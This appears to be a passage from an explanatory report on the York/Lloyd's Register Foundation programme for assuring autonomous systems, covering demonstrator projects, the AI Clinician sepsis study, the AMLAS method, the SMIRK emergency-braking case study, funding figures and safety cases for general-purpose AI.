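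The Foundation also took up cybersecurity, though apparently not as part of its work on robotics. By mid-2018 it was planning a foresight review on the subject and a programme with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to help company boards make decisions about cybersecurity. *Curiosity, connected* does not link either plan to robots.

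## What York and others have done about the gaps since

The York programme started by breaking the problem into the 14 barriers that Kelly listed. Several concern evidence, such as verification, validation, the role of simulation, and how to train and test AI. Others concern people, including handover, explanations and how much risk the public will accept. One, "bounding behaviour", concerns keeping a machine within safe limits. The "adaptation" barrier covers the review's hardest question. Kelly made it more precise by asking whether engineers can reason about learning in operation before a system goes into use, or must keep doing so while it runs.

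### The demonstrator projects

Outside teams worked on these barriers in trial projects called "demonstrators", using prototypes or real deployments. The first five covered assistive robots, construction machinery, factory robots, medication in a hospital's intensive care unit, and road vehicles. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, describe 22 projects, some of which match a barrier closely:

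| Barrier | Project | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | SafeSCAD | Built a neural network to predict how a driver will take over, including how quickly |
| Bounding behaviour | BOAUT | Studied the limits within which autonomous ships stay safe when they leave their planned paths |
| Explanations | SAX | Studied what users, developers and regulators need to have explained, and developed algorithms that give causes for driving decisions |
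| Monitoring | ALADDIN | Developed ways to detect faults and abnormal behaviour in unmanned marine vehicles |
| Systems of systems | SUCCESS | Examined the safety of construction machines that work together |

The portfolio totalled 26 projects and more than £5.5 million, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. The average was about £210,000 per project, towards the lower end of the range McDermid offered in 2018.

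### A demonstrator in intensive care

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the right doses are hard to judge. A team at Imperial College London had built the AI Clinician, a program that suggests both doses for an individual patient over time. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the highest total reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and negative if the patient had died. The program learned from hospital records of what doctors had already done, without experimenting on patients.

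Researchers from Imperial and York then examined whether its advice was safe. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions, and counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 data points.

| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
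|---|---|---|
| No vasopressors and little or no fluid, for a patient with low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressors, for a patient with high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, for a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, for a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The original AI Clinician recommended these hazardous decisions less often than doctors made them, although the difference was not statistically significant for patients with signs of too little fluid. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, chosen by trial and error. Doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions in the training data. The original program recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929.

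The penalty helped, but the retrained program still recommended 88% as many hazardous decisions as the doctors had made. A penalty makes the program less likely to recommend a dangerous dose but doesn't rule it out. Engineers could add a separate check that blocks such doses, but it would also block them for patients who need them, such as some people with brain injuries whose doctors want their blood pressure high.

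The definitions are also rough. Doctors broke the first rule more often than they kept it, mainly with less ill patients, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some may have tolerated low blood pressure on purpose. Part of the program's advantage may come from following a rule that doctors had good reason to break. All the figures come from past records, so they show what the program would have advised but not what would have happened to the patients. In a further study, described in the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, the team put 40 doctors in a simulated intensive care unit to find out what made them trust or question the program.

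### What the programme produced

*The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, from the University of York, reports 26 demonstrators, 169 peer-reviewed papers and more than 1,000 people trained between 2018 and 2023. The programme also contributed to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications. These totals measure activity, so they don't show how much the £12 million improved safety. Many of the projects studied prototypes or simulations, so they had few accidents to prevent.

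Preston and colleagues, who all work at York, make a more specific criticism. Only one of the 22 projects they reviewed, ASSIST, applied a method for understanding the wider system of people, tasks and organisations that the machine would join. ASSIST adapted an AI platform first piloted in Copenhagen for the Welsh ambulance service, and its researchers used observations and interviews to study how the service works. Preston and colleagues think the AI Clinician project would have benefited from a similar study. This gap matters because a program that gives good advice can still cause harm if it changes how nurses and doctors check each other's work. The criticism is more credible because Habli, one of those colleagues, also helped write the programme's main method.

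### How AMLAS works

That method is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out how to build a safety case for one machine-learning component, such as the part of a car that recognises pedestrians. It has six stages:

1. Scoping. Engineers start with the safety requirements for the whole system and work out what the component must contribute. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component may have to locate the pedestrians on or near it.
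2. Safety requirements. They turn this into something they can measure. In one example, the box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.
3. Data management. They specify the data they need and assemble separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Model learning. They train the model and test it on the internal set.
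5. Verification. They check the model independently of its development, using data that played no part in training, mathematical proof, or both.
6. Deployment. They install the model, test the complete system in realistic scenarios and arrange to monitor it in use.

Each stage ends with a written argument that links its evidence to a safety claim, and together these arguments make up the component's safety case. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows that the model misses pedestrians in certain conditions, the team may have to collect new data or reconsider the requirements.

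The second stage lets engineers work without the missing specification by setting limits on how often, and by how much, the model may be wrong. Much of the difficulty then lies in the data, because a low error rate means little if the test images don't resemble real road scenes.

AMLAS also leaves some of the hardest decisions to others. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts or regulators to set the targets for acceptable risk, and the component's safety case rests on the assumption that the requirements for the whole system are right. York published a companion method for whole systems, SACE, in 2022. AMLAS does not remove the handover problem either. In one of its examples, a car designed for daylight returns control to the driver when the light drops too low. This may work at dusk, when the light fades slowly, but not at the entrance to a tunnel.

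### SMIRK, an independent test of the method

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) believe that *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. They came from the Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and several companies. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, where it protects pedestrians on country roads.

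A radar first detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then examines the camera image and decides whether the object is a person. A second network, part of what the team calls a "safety cage", rejects anything that doesn't resemble the training images, so that the car does not brake suddenly for a traffic cone. If both networks accept the object, the car brakes as hard as it can.

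The safety case consists of 34 items, including requirements, data sets, test results and arguments. For verification, the team used 208,884 simulated images that it had not used in training. The table shows the main results, which are for distances up to 80 metres unless otherwise stated.

| What Borg and colleagues measured | Limit they tested | First network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
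| Correct detections | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first network made too many false detections, so SMIRK needed the safety cage. The cage reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The limits permit this trade-off, but whether it is a good one depends on what the driver can do. A driver can do almost nothing when a false detection makes the car brake without warning. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one where an attentive driver could still prevent a collision by braking.

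The test behind the last row is looser than the written requirement. The requirement allows the system to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image runs, but Borg and colleagues tested against a limit of 3%. At 2.3%, the complete system passes their test but fails their written requirement. Outsiders can find such discrepancies because the team published the whole safety case, which few companies do. Even in this project, the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

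The system also performed worse than its average when something partly blocked the view. With the safety cage on, it missed the pedestrian in 226 (22%) of 1,031 such images. The team recorded this problem in an error log, as AMLAS requires, so that designers of other parts of the car could allow for it.

The team then ran 25 scenarios in which a pedestrian was on course to be hit. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23 of them. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second (58 km/h). In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. The recognition component worked correctly in both cases, but there was too little road left to stop. SMIRK also never braked for simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids, in 13 scenarios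 that included them. That result is weak evidence about real roads, because the simulator contained only what someone had put there.

SMIRK is good evidence that outsiders can follow AMLAS and that doing so exposes awkward choices, but much weaker evidence that a system is safe if it passes. The 93% target, for instance, comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Engineers still need another way to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

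### Learning in operation remains open

Hawkins and colleagues say AMLAS has a "primary focus on off-line supervised learning", in which developers train a model on labelled examples before they install it. AMLAS therefore answers only part of the review's question, because Lane and colleagues also wanted to know how to certify a machine that keeps learning in use.

AMLAS allows for updates by requiring developers to repeat the deployment stage whenever they replace the component. This suits a company that releases a new version every few months, but a robot that changes a little on every shift would need the same work after every shift. The monitoring in the sixth stage can warn when the camera's images are unlike the training data, but it doesn't show whether a newly learned behaviour is safe.

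York's researchers knew about this gap from the start. In 2018 Kelly wrote that "classical safety processes cannot address operational learning" and listed research on "dynamic assurance", which continues while the system runs. The programme also planned work on deep reinforcement learning. The AI Clinician was a step towards that, and it showed that engineers can apply the principles of AMLAS beyond supervised learning. However, it learned everything from old records. Like SMIRK, a reinforcement learner can stay unchanged in use, so assuring one does not solve the problem of learning in operation.

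York later set up a doctoral training centre for "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems", which opened for its first applications in December 2023. The name suggests the university still saw safety after deployment as a subject for new research.

### The Centre for Assuring Autonomy and its money

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy succeeded the programme in April 2024, with McDermid as director. Its researchers work mainly on shipping, transport, and health and social care. The centre says its researchers showed regulators and industry in January 2025 how they had assured a robotic arm for dismantling nuclear facilities.

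The Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes itself as a £10 million partnership between the Foundation and York. Lloyd's Register Foundation's project page, *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, repeats that figure but lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. If the £13.9 million is everything the Foundation has committed to York since 2017, only £3.9 million of it is left for the Centre after the original £10 million award, and the university or other partners would have to supply the remaining £6.1 million. Alternatively, the Centre's £10 million could be the original award under a new name. Neither organisation gives a breakdown, so the figures can't be reconciled. The Foundation's page also appears to date the review to 2018 instead of 2016, although its wording could mean that the partnership began in 2018.

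The Foundation is no longer the only large funder of this work at York. In 2019 the university announced a £35 million research facility for safe autonomy, and the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) pays for the doctoral centre.

### From robots to general-purpose AI

The review was about machines with fairly definite jobs, and AMLAS assumes the same kind of machine. Its first stage requires a description of the system and its operating environment. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, can't fully describe either, because customers will use the model in ways the developer hasn't thought of.

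In March 2025 York researchers published *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which extends their approach to such models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper proposes a safety case for the whole system in its setting, whether its AI is narrow or general-purpose, with particular attention to new hazards from a model's advanced abilities. A month later the Centre won funding to study how developers could safely use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in fully autonomous driving. A model that drives a car is an easier case to assess for safety than a chatbot, because it has a definite job and engineers can list many of the ways it might kill someone.

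A developer could fairly reply that it has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows all the systems it will be used in. For that decision, it needs evidence about the model itself, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. Safety engineers could answer that this evidence doesn't show that a particular hospital or carmaker can use the model safely. Both points seem right, so the developer needs a case for releasing the model, and each organisation that builds it into something dangerous needs a separate case for using it.

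In a March 2026 paper, Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticised AI developers' own safety cases. They gave the doctoral centre as their affiliation, so the paper should not be counted as a result of the Foundation's grant without further evidence.

### The review's timeline in 2026

The review's forecast of assurance processes by 2026 was a good one for systems that learn before deployment. AMLAS came out in February 2021, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that BS 30440, a draft British standard for healthcare AI, refers to it.

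Progress varies by industry. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an aerospace supplier, write that American and European aviation regulators are still developing their methods for machine learning, and that the two sets of methods currently differ. Aviation may be slower because its regulators demand more evidence before anything flies.

The forecast was too optimistic about machines that learn in operation, although lawmakers have started to deal with them. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk system may continue to learn after sale without a new assessment if its maker defined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The rule gives engineers no method for showing that those changes are safe, and it doesn't help with changes that nobody predicted.

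In the review, Lane and colleagues expected self-driving vehicles on city streets between 2026 and 2031. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened a taxi service without drivers to the public earlier than that, in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2024. If Lane and colleagues meant that such vehicles would be ordinary in most cities, there are still five years left for their forecast to come true. The cities that already have driverless cars got them while engineers and regulators were still working out how to assure the machine learning inside them.
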